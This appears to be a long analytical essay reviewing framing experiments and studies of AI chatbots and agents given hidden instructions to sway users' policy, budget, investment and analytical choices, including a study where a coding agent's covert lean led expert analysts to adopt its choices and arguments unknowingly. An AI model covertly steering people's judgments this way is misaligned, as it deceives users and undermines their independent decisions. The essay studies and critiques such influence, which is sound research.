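In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of American college students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player decides whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told some pairs that it was the Community Game and others that it was the Wall Street Game. The rules and payoffs were identical, but about two-thirds of the players cooperated in the Community Game and only about a third in the Wall Street Game.

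People who knew the players could not predict who would cooperate. Students with a reputation for cooperating were no more likely to do so than students with a reputation for defecting. The predictors also greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. Liberman and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions. A minister who is sure that an advisor's choice of words makes no difference could also be underestimating its effect.

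The game's name may have affected cooperation mainly by changing what players expected from each other. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tested this in *Social Framing Effects* (2012), with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. The name again affected cooperation when both players moved at the same time. The effect disappeared when one player moved after the other, and also when only one player had a choice to make. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too.

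That makes the result hard to apply to AI advice, because both players in these games knew the name. In the border crisis, a model might tell the western leader that the two armies have a coordination problem. The western leader would have no reason to think the eastern leader had heard the same thing, and so no new reason to expect restraint. The games would be a better comparison if both governments consulted similar models and each knew the other did.

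The effect also depends on who is playing, so a frame that changes choices in one country may not change them in another. In *The Janus Face of Cooperation*, Walkowitz and Goerg (2007) ran prisoner's dilemmas with Palestinian and Israeli participants, who could choose how much to cooperate. One version presented the decision in terms of benefits to the other player, and the other in terms of harm. Palestinians cooperated substantially more in the benefit version, while Israelis cooperated about as much in both.

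### Rival accounts of a war

Foreign policy experiments are less tidy than games but closer to what an advisor does. In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students in a course on international conflict what the United States should do in an invented crisis, in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. One version contained small reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War.

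None of these details were relevant to whether the United States should step in, but students who read the Second World War version recommended a more interventionist response. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, so the reminders seem to have affected their recommendations without their noticing. If AI advice works like this, a study that measures only whether people take up the AI's framing could miss its effect on their choices.

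In *Making Sense of Issues Through Media Frames*, Berinsky and Kinder (2006) had people read news reports about the 1999 Kosovo crisis, arranged as a story that either favoured or discouraged American intervention. The story affected people's opinions about what the government should do, which facts they remembered, and how they grouped those facts in memory. The effect on memory is more worrying than the change in opinion, because someone who has grouped the facts of a crisis under "humanitarian disaster" may later find it harder to think of arguments against intervening, even if they don't remember where that description came from.

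Some of this effect may come from the information in each story rather than its emphasis, as Cacciatore and colleagues' objection suggests. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus take a similar view in their 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information More than Emphasis Changes Opinions*. If they are right, a model's framing habit should matter less to a minister who has already read the full intelligence file than to a member of the public who learns about the crisis from the model.

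### The average effect is smaller than the famous ones

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A random person from the group with the higher average would score above a random person from the other group about 56 percent of the time with a d of 0.2 and 64 percent with a d of 0.5, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

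Suppose support for sending troops, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 25 points. A medium effect would then move the average by about 12 points and a small one by 5. Such a shift could decide a close cabinet vote, but most people would stay on their original side.

The 600-lives result was far above this range. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues put the original effect at 1.13 in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). When they repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, they found an average effect of 0.60. An effect of 0.60 is roughly what you would get if 63 percent of people chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 37 percent when they read about lives lost. The effect is easy to reproduce, but about half as large as the original experiment suggested.

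Results for moral judgments are similar. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral problem in positive or negative terms. The average effect was 0.50 in experiments that compared separate groups. The true average is probably lower, because the researchers found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect.

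The best summary for politics is *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), which combined 138 experiments. Framing had medium-sized effects on people's political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. Framing effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour is the most important of these findings for AI advice, though it isn't obvious whether a policy decision is more like an attitude or a behaviour. Someone who ticks "send troops" in an experiment faces no consequences, so the answer resembles an attitude. A minister who sends them has to defend the decision, find the money and live with the result. Experiments that only ask for a recommendation will therefore probably overstate how much a frame would change real decisions. Liberman and colleagues' players did change their behaviour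 with money at stake, but the game was unfamiliar and its name was one of the few clues to what the other player would do.

### Competing frames and fading effects

Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competition between frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked people about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants read one frame, such as free speech, and others read opposing frames, such as free speech and public safety. Competition changed the effect of framing but didn't eliminate it. A frame's effect depended mostly on how strong people found it and less on how often it was repeated.

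That could limit the effect of a model's framing habit. Stability and coordination are relevant to almost any conflict, so mentioning them may not give people a compelling reason to act in a particular case. For example, people would find it hard to disagree that "both sides benefit from predictability," but they could easily forget it.

The effect of a frame also depends on timing. For *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman had people read opposing messages either together or days or weeks apart. One of their two issues was the Patriot Act, the American counterterrorism law of 2001, which a writer can present as protection against terrorism or as a threat to civil liberties. Opposing messages cancelled out when people read them together. When people read them apart, most gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought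 carefully about each message as they read it formed an opinion early and tended to keep it.

Framing effects can last if nothing contradicts them. In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese measured the effects of a news frame at several intervals and still found them after two weeks, mainly among people who knew a moderate amount about politics.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, thought this was a serious flaw, since people outside a laboratory usually choose their own information. They ran an experiment over time on health care policy and let participants choose what to read. The effect of the first frame people saw did not fade as it usually does, and they kept the opinion they had formed from it. The effect matched what happens when researchers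 repeat an early frame several times. A likely reason is that people looked for information that suited that opinion.

The same thing could easily happen in a conversation with a chatbot. The user decides what to ask next, and an opening answer about missing boundary markers invites a question about how to replace them rather than one about allies. But health care was a familiar and partisan issue for Americans at the time, so people may be less stubborn about a border they had never heard of the day before.

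### Politicians and other professionals

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from framing. Tversky and Kahneman saw the 600-lives reversal among university faculty and physicians as well as students, and the Israeli pilots were as sensitive to a game's name as the undergraduates.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. Framing strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks. The politicians were also more likely than the citizens to stick with a policy presented as the status quo and to keep investing in a failing project. The last tendency suggests that politicians, like the racetrack bettor, may be slow to accept a loss and measure gains and losses from their current position.

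*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer, brought together 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. Not all of the treatments were frames. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where elites and the public disagree on foreign policy, much of the gap comes from elites' characteristics, such as their education, rather than from their expertise.

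So there is little reason to assume that officials are immune to framing. But a politician who fills in a questionnaire alone lacks most of what surrounds a real decision, including human advisers who frame the problem in their own ways. A short survey problem about an invented disease also can't capture the settled ideas of an official who has worked on one border for ten years.

### Do common biases favour hawks?

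A frame has to compete with the ideas that people bring to a conflict, and those ideas may not be neutral. In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that well-known psychological biases make hawkish advice sound more convincing than it should. By hawks they mean people who tend to favour force and doubt the value of concessions. They reviewed the biases documented by psychologists and found that almost all of them favour hawks.

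People tend to explain an opponent's hostile acts by the opponent's character and their own by the situation. In the border crisis, this bias would first lead western officials to see the two eastern battalions as proof of bad intentions, while eastern officials would see them as a precaution after warning shots. Each government would probably overrate its chances in a fight, because people are usually too optimistic about their own abilities and their control over events. A leader who felt the valley was already being lost would also be tempted to gamble, as prospect theory predicts.

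Negotiators tend to think less of a proposal because the other side made it, a bias called reactive devaluation. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it lower when told it came from the Palestinians.

Kahneman and Renshon argue that hawkish arguments start with an advantage unrelated to the facts of the case. They don't conclude that hawks are always wrong, citing the British debates before the Second World War, in which the doves misjudged Hitler.

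One reply is that, under prospect theory itself, loss aversion pushes a leader towards war only if the leader sees the present situation as a loss. A leader who is satisfied with the current border and sees war as a threat to it should be cautious, like the one in the earlier example who wants a 69 percent chance of success. The list of biases may also leave out mistakes that favour doves, since wishful thinking can make a government underrate the threat from an enemy as well as overrate its own army.

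In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), Dominic Johnson argues that biases such as overconfidence and suspicion of opponents can give states an advantage in international politics and are not simply errors. A state that expects the worst is harder to surprise, he argues, and a confident one keeps trying. This is plausible for some cases, but showing that the biases are useful on average doesn't show that they help in a particular crisis.

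*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were just as biased as individuals in three large experiments on reactive devaluation, the tendency to see harmful acts as intentional, and risk-taking to avoid losses. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as badly as homogeneous ones. Although the participants were not ministers or generals, these results are a fairly strong answer to another common objection, that governments decide in groups and discussion should filter out individual mistakes.

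If Kahneman and Renshon are right, a model's stability framing may have less effect than adversarial framing of the same length. Western officials already suspect that the eastern battalions are a threat, so a description that confirms this meets little resistance, while one that presents the battalions as a reaction to the warning shots has to overcome that suspicion.

### One advisor, one frame and no rival

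Someone who discusses a conflict only with a model and gets the same frame each time is in the situation where framing experiments find their larger effects. No opposing frame cancels the first one, the user encounters it before settling on a view, and each new conversation can renew its effect before it fades. On this evidence, the user's description of the conflict and general attitude should shift by a small to medium amount and stay shifted as long as the consultations continue. The effect on the final decision should be smaller.

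The model's frame should matter most to people who are new to the conflict and have no colleagues to argue with. An experienced official can recall competing frames even when working alone. Repeating the frame will probably prolong its effect more than increase it, since Chong and Druckman found that a frame's strength matters more than its frequency.

An AI advisor's framing habit is also likely to be milder than frames researchers wrote to move people, so its effect is harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a medium effect, and about 390 in each group for a small one. We could therefore conclude very little from a study of a few dozen officials that found no effect.

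## Can an AI advisor change a policy choice by framing alone?

People who talk to a chatbot instructed to lean one way change their policy choices, usually by a small to medium amount. Framing alone is less clearly the cause, because in the policy experiments the chatbot also argued for a particular choice. When one team kept the recommendation and the facts the same and varied only the emphasis, people still changed their minds more often, but they were ranking shares in drug companies rather than choosing policies. The main experiment on a military question was designed to isolate framing but failed to do so.

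### Three chatbots and the US defence budget

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked American adults what the United States should do with its defence budget. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (a substantial cut) to 8 (a substantial increase). They then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and answered again. The decrease bot argued for cutting the budget, the increase bot argued for raising it, and the neutral bot asked balanced questions. Nobody told the participants that some of the bots favoured a side.

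The researchers recruited 514 people and analysed the answers of 336, although the group sizes in their table of averages add up to 338. The last column below shows each difference divided by 1.12 points, the standard deviation of the changes within a group.

| Chatbot | People | Average change | Difference from neutral | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.44 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
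| Neutral | 123 | −0.25 | | |
| Increase | 116 | +0.18 | +0.43 | +0.39 |

The increase bot's effect was between small and medium by conventional standards. The two persuasive bots differed by 0.56 standard deviations, but that gap combines two effects in opposite directions, so it overstates the effect of either bot alone.

The decrease bot's effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), although Wise and colleagues write in their summary that both persuasive bots caused significant shifts compared with the neutral one. They point to a before-and-after test in which only the decrease group changed significantly. But the neutral group's support for spending fell more than half as much as the decrease group's, so much of that change probably wasn't caused by the bot's arguments. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect, since reliably detecting one of 0.17 standard deviations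 would take more than 500 people in each group.

The study also reports how many people moved in each direction, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. With the neutral bot, 24 people raised their preferred level of spending and 17 lowered it, yet the average fell by a quarter of a point. For both to be true, the 17 must have come down by an average of more than three points. If the counts are right and the average is wrong, the decrease bot worked better than the table suggests, since 32 of its 99 users lowered their preference, compared with 17 of 122 in the neutral group. The increase bot's effect appears in both the averages and the counts, where 47 of its 115 users raised their preference, compared with 24 of 122 in the neutral group.

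### Was it framing?

Wise and colleagues conclude that value framing alone can change people's choices. They use "value framing" to mean presenting an issue in terms of a value the listener may hold, such as fiscal responsibility. Their instructions to the bots don't support this conclusion. The decrease bot's prompt included "Persuasively convince the user to decrease the military budget", and the increase bot's prompt was the same except for the direction. They told the neutral bot to avoid persuading anyone.

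Both persuasive bots also had instructions to draw on fiscal conservatism without naming it. For the decrease bot this meant lower deficits, and for the increase bot it meant protecting essential spending. So the recommendation changed while the nominal value stayed the same. A test of framing needs the reverse, such as two bots that recommend the same cut, with one talking about debt and the other about peace.

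The facts probably varied too, because the conversations were open-ended even though the researchers gave every bot the same budget information. In the researchers' reading of the transcripts, some liberals who moved up after talking to the increase bot had learned something new from it, such as the military's role in infrastructure and technology. One liberal went from 3 to 6 after a conversation about jobs, innovation and safe trade routes. This is at least partly persuasion by information, so Cacciatore and colleagues' objection to emphasis framing applies fully.

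The increase bot's case for a bigger military rested partly on economic stability, so here too calm vocabulary supported a hard choice.

Ratings of spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment did not differ significantly between the groups. If the conversations had changed how people saw security in general, the national security rating should probably have changed along with the defence rating. People seem more likely to have accepted an argument about defence spending alone, although the study could have missed a small effect on the other ratings.

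The 178 missing people had connection errors, sent fewer than six messages, or didn't finish the questionnaire. Their absence is a further problem because someone who found a bot pushy would be more likely to leave early, and losing those people would make the persuasive bots look more effective than they were. The remaining groups are no more uneven in size than chance would produce, so there is no sign that one bot drove away many more people than another, but the bots could still have lost different kinds of people.

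A demand effect is also likely. The researchers didn't mention persuasion until the end, but six messages of argument about defence spending would have made the purpose fairly obvious.

### The backfire claim

The study's second claim is that a mismatch between a bot's message and a person's values often causes a backfire, moving the person's opinion away from the position the bot argued for. If backfires were common, a model with a habit of stability framing could make hawkish officials more hawkish. Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the decrease bot and more than half of liberals resisted the increase bot.

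The comparison they needed was with people of the same politics who talked to the neutral bot.

| Group and chatbot | Moved up | Moved down | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, decrease bot | 12 of 35 (34%) | 8 (23%) | 15 (43%) |
| Conservatives, neutral bot | 9 of 35 (26%) | 6 (17%) | 20 (57%) |
| Liberals, increase bot | 23 of 62 (37%) | 7 (11%) | 32 (52%) |
| Liberals, neutral bot | 9 of 68 (13%) | 9 (13%) | 50 (74%) |

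Twelve conservatives wanted more defence spending after talking to the bot that argued for less, compared with nine after talking to the neutral bot. A difference of three people is well within chance. The number of conservatives who wanted less spending was also slightly higher with the bot that argued for less, so that bot seems to have shifted a few people in each direction. Confusingly, the researchers also write that eight of the 12 "selected a lower spending preference".

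Liberals showed no sign of a backfire. A smaller share of them moved down with the increase bot than with the neutral bot, and nearly three times as large a share moved up. The researchers reach their figure of more than half by counting the 32 liberals who didn't change their answer as backfire. By that definition the neutral bot caused more backfire, since 50 of its 68 liberals didn't change their answer either, yet the researchers report none for it.

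Some liberals' views may have hardened without their numbers showing it. Of the 62 who talked to the increase bot, 46 started at 3 or below, and anyone already at 1 could not go lower. Many argued with the bot, and one told it in capital letters that it was wrong. Their written explanations sometimes became firmer even when their number stayed the same. But people who argue with a chatbot and then repeat their original answer have only resisted it. These figures suggest that an adviser who pushes against someone's politics will be ignored fairly often, and they give little reason to expect the push to backfire.

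### A mayor's budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, to play a city mayor dividing leftover funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants submitted a first budget to GPT-3.5 Turbo, read its feedback, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal lean for some participants and a conservative lean for others, while a control group talked to a neutral version.

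Democrats who consulted the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal model added 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare, mostly by cutting public safety. In both cases, about 8 percent of the budget moved from one party's priorities to the other's after a conversation of about five messages.

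These are raw changes, so some of the movement might have happened with the neutral model too. But 12 of the 16 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, and people moved even when the model leaned against their own party, which is further evidence against a general backfire effect.

Fisher and colleagues then examined how the models had argued by having GPT-4 label each conversation for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, and separately for frames. People checked a sample and found about 95 percent of the labels correct. The techniques didn't differ significantly between the versions of the model, though the result was close (p = 0.07), but the frames clearly did. Compared with the neutral version, the conservative model stood out most for its security, safety and policy evaluation frames ("the safety of our citizens"), and the liberal model for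 its fairness and economic frames ("a more equitable society").

This makes it plausible that a political lean reaches users mainly through emphasis framing, but it doesn't show that the frames changed how participants allocated the budget. A model that talks about safety will usually also advise the mayor to spend more on it, and 48 percent of participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget. Earlier work had found that a slanted writing assistant could change the views people expressed, but it didn't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of the wording either.

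About 54 percent of the people who talked to a partisan model recognised that it was biased, and it seems to have influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else, though the study may have been too small to detect partial protection from recognising the bias. An explicit warning seems to help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, when they had received a strong cue that the model favoured the opposing party. Such a warning is easy to write for a partisan model but much harder to write for a framing habit, because few people would think of a preference for stability as a bias.

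### The same advice with a different emphasis

The cleanest test of emphasis is an investment study, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). In it, 240 American investors ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. They assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in advance and had it argue for that ranking in six fixed steps, using only the facts on the companies' profile cards.

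For half the participants, the model also tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values. Someone who valued security might hear "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, and a check of the transcripts found that the model covered about as much of the evidence in each version.

With the tailored emphasis, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. They also ended up closer to the model's ranking. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance by adding up how many places each company was from its position in the model's ranking, which gives 0, 2 or 4. The average participant moved 1.48 places closer with tailoring and 0.98 without, a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. Some of the extra changes didn't bring people closer to the model's ranking, so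 tailoring also seems to have made people more willing to reconsider in general.

The model's conversational style mattered less. More people changed their ranking when the model matched its tone, length and punctuation to their personality, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) similarly found that AI rewrites made partisan news more acceptable to the other side only when they addressed its ideological framing, and that softer language alone didn't help. If this holds for advice on conflict, what a model chooses to emphasise matters more than how politely it writes.

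The result is harder to interpret because tailoring had no detectable effect on participants' separate ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company. In both groups, these ratings moved towards the model's view by about 27 points out of a possible 200. So the emphasis changed whether people reordered the companies without noticeably changing how attractive they found them. Perhaps it tips decisions that are already close, which would limit its effect on an official with a strong preference.

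Participants didn't rate the tailored model as more trustworthy, more intelligent or more likely to be right, though they did report that it had influenced them more. Ratings can also overstate an advisor's effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people judged AI advisors more convincing than human ones but donated no differently after talking to them.

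Unlike a framing habit, tailoring also changes with the user, so an experiment with a standard explanation is more relevant. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could revise the portfolio. Half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation's logic.

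About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Of the people who made any change, 95 percent moved towards the advice, and on average they went about halfway. The explanation made no detectable difference. Choi and colleagues didn't compare rival frames, so a sharper contrast in wording might have had an effect. But the study suggests that when an adviser uses the same wording for every user, the recommendation matters much more than the reasons given for it.

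Equivalence framing can also affect choices made in a chatbot conversation. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, used a chatbot to give 1,648 people six classic choice problems. One resembled the 600-lives problem, and another described the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. In three others, including a budget allocation, the chatbot either presented the options neutrally or described one as the status quo. People showed the familiar framing effects and preferred the option described as the status quo.

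Before the choice, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions about topics such as music. Others had to keep track of several performers, each described by comparison with earlier ones. The harder conversation strengthened the biases in some of the problems. A crisis briefing is closer to the harder version, so a phrase like "keeping the ceasefire" may influence an official more at the end of a long, complicated exchange than at the start. However, the bot in this experiment gave no advice, and the researchers wrote its frames.

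### Slants that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, someone designed the slant. Researchers at the University of California San Diego came closer to testing a habit by using slants that models had introduced on their own while summarising product reviews. They had 70 people read either the original reviews or the AI summaries. According to the university's article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for readers of the originals. The article describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 percent.

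The effect is large because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became a positive summary. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had found that the summary's tone differed from the original's in about 22 percent of cases across reviews and news interviews. But among the product reviews, only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of summaries went from negative to positive, depending on the model. If only those summaries affected buyers, and each raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect over all summaries would be less than one point.

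Experiments that instruct an AI to lean one way can overstate how much a slant matters, because a slant with a strong effect when it appears can still matter little on average if it seldom appears. Stability framing may be different, since the six models in the classroom exercise used it in about a third of their primary frames.

In product reviews, the most common slant was turning a positive text into a neutral one. In news interviews, it was turning a negative text into a neutral one, though the models also made a fair number of neutral texts negative. So a large part of the unrequested slant toned the text down. Toning down an angry diplomatic message could hide how close a government is to acting. However, Alessa and colleagues tested small or old models, and current ones may summarise more faithfully.

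In one task of Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants asked a model about obscure policies before giving their opinions. On policies that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law from 1900, even the supposedly neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side. The model with a deliberate liberal slant had no further effect. A hidden slant in the neutral model could explain this, but so could the facts, since a plain description of a wildlife law may be enough to make people like it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Some border crises are failures of coordination, so the same difficulty would arise with a model that described most of them that way.

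### Frames against facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that information persuades people more than framing does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position and assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

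A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points. Moral reframing, in which the model presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points on average, a much weaker result than for the drug companies. People probably had firmer opinions about British politics than about three anonymous shares.

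The increase bot in the defence study moved people by 0.43 points on a scale with a range of seven, or about 6 percent. That is slightly less than the effect of an ordinary persuasive conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the countries, issues and scales differ, but the result can be explained without assuming that value framing is especially persuasive.

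The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. It explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

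A framing habit could still do harm, because frames and facts are hard to separate in practice. Moral reframing may have done badly partly because it left less room for evidence. A model that frames the invented border crisis as a coordination failure will bring up facts that fit, such as the unanswered hotline. If the estimate of 0.30 points per claim applied here, ten more true facts on the coordination side would be associated with a shift of about three points. That estimate comes from models that were trying to persuade, so an ordinary advisor would probably have less effect. But a habit that determines which facts the user hears should matter more than one that only adds the word "stability" to a balanced account.

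## Do people take over the AI's reasons and words as their own?

People who work with a slanted model often repeat its arguments when they explain their choices, and most of them don't notice the slant. In the one experiment that measured both, the effect on what people wrote was more than twice as large as the effect on what they later said they believed. None of the experiments was about an international conflict, and in nearly all of them the researchers had instructed the model to favor one side.

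### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Most people assume that an expert who uses an AI agent keeps control of the important judgments, according to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's study *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The specialists used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to evaluate an advisory programme for an invented farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

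On the way they had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. The data scientist Stephen Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the full set:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much each group changed over time | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustments |
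| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |

For each analyst and choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time.

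Someone who ignored the agent would still match the coin half the time, so the agent did not determine all of the 86 percent of choices that matched. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72 percent of the choices, and half of the remaining 28 percent matched it by luck. Even 72 percent is a very large effect for honest advice to trained people.

The agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already taken a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that these analysts switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in about 7 percent when it agreed. Cases where the analyst had already taken a side were probably a minority, because the agent gave its view first in 77 percent of decisions.

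Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. Seventy-seven percent repeated the agent's talking points, some almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures are good evidence that analysts adopted the agent's arguments, but it is easy to read too much into them. The 77 percent counts everyone who reused at least one argument, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), and each analyst had several choices to justify. Some of the arguments are also standard ones that analysts might make without an agent, such as that crop prices and wages don't distort yield per hectare. The fair comparison is therefore with analysts who chose the same option on their own. The near-verbatim answers are harder to explain as standard arguments.

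The 15 percent doesn't show that people were hiding anything, either. Analysts who have to defend a statistical method normally give statistical reasons, and would probably leave out a colleague's help too. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

The analysts had good reasons to go along with the agent. Of another 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, six (55 percent) produced analyses with serious flaws, compared with three of the 50 (6 percent) who used the agent. These numbers are small and the 11 picked their own group, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the tool. Still, users have some reason to trust an agent that gets the code right, and they may extend that trust to questions where it has no special authority.

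The trial had other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis. They knew the methods but not the subject. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Lasser (2026) points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task was also fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Lasser guesses that people are harder to move when a task matters to them and the AI's slant goes against their own views. An official who has worked on one border for ten years would meet both conditions.

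When the researchers didn't tell the agent which way to lean, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, KIberblick reports, so it had strong preferences of its own. This result doesn't show whether an agent without such instructions would argue for its preferences as hard as the instructed agents did.

If it did, the main effect would be more agreement between people. Two analysts who each follow their agent 86 percent of the time, and whose agents lean the same way, will make the same choice about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), even if they would otherwise have split evenly. Their reports would then appear to confirm each other. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus among teams that use the same model.

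### How small choices reach the final recommendation

The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation. It raised support for the favoured option by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cut-off. With 50 people, the true effect could be close to zero or quite large. The lean may also have made analysts more likely to recommend something inconsistent with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (23 points, p = 0.11).

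By that stage, the earlier choices had largely settled the matter. The cooperative's board wanted the programme to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, and each of the four choices could move the estimate by several points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Suppose one set of choices gives an estimate of 1 percent. Measuring yield per unit of cost adds two points and weighting by production adds another two, so the estimate rises to 5 percent and the programme passes. The analyst has never discussed with the agent whether to expand the programme, and can truthfully say that the recommendation follows from the numbers.

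The analytical choices seem to have influenced the recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips that set the four choices were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysis leaves out anyone who chose the compromise on offer, a one-year trial. If anyone did, it rests on fewer than 50 cases, and somebody should repeat it. But the idea that defensible choices can reverse a conclusion is well established. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

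Advice on conflict contains choices of this kind too. Suppose the western government in the border crisis asks a model whether the valley has become more dangerous. Someone has to decide whether to count crossings, shots or battalions, whether to start from last year or the last war, and whether to include the unanswered hotline. A model with a stability habit might suggest tracking incidents and failed calls, while one with an adversarial habit might suggest the balance of forces. These measures produce different trend lines, and the minister then draws a conclusion without the model's help. An experiment that only measures whether people followed the model's recommendation would miss this influence.

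### Writing with a slanted assistant

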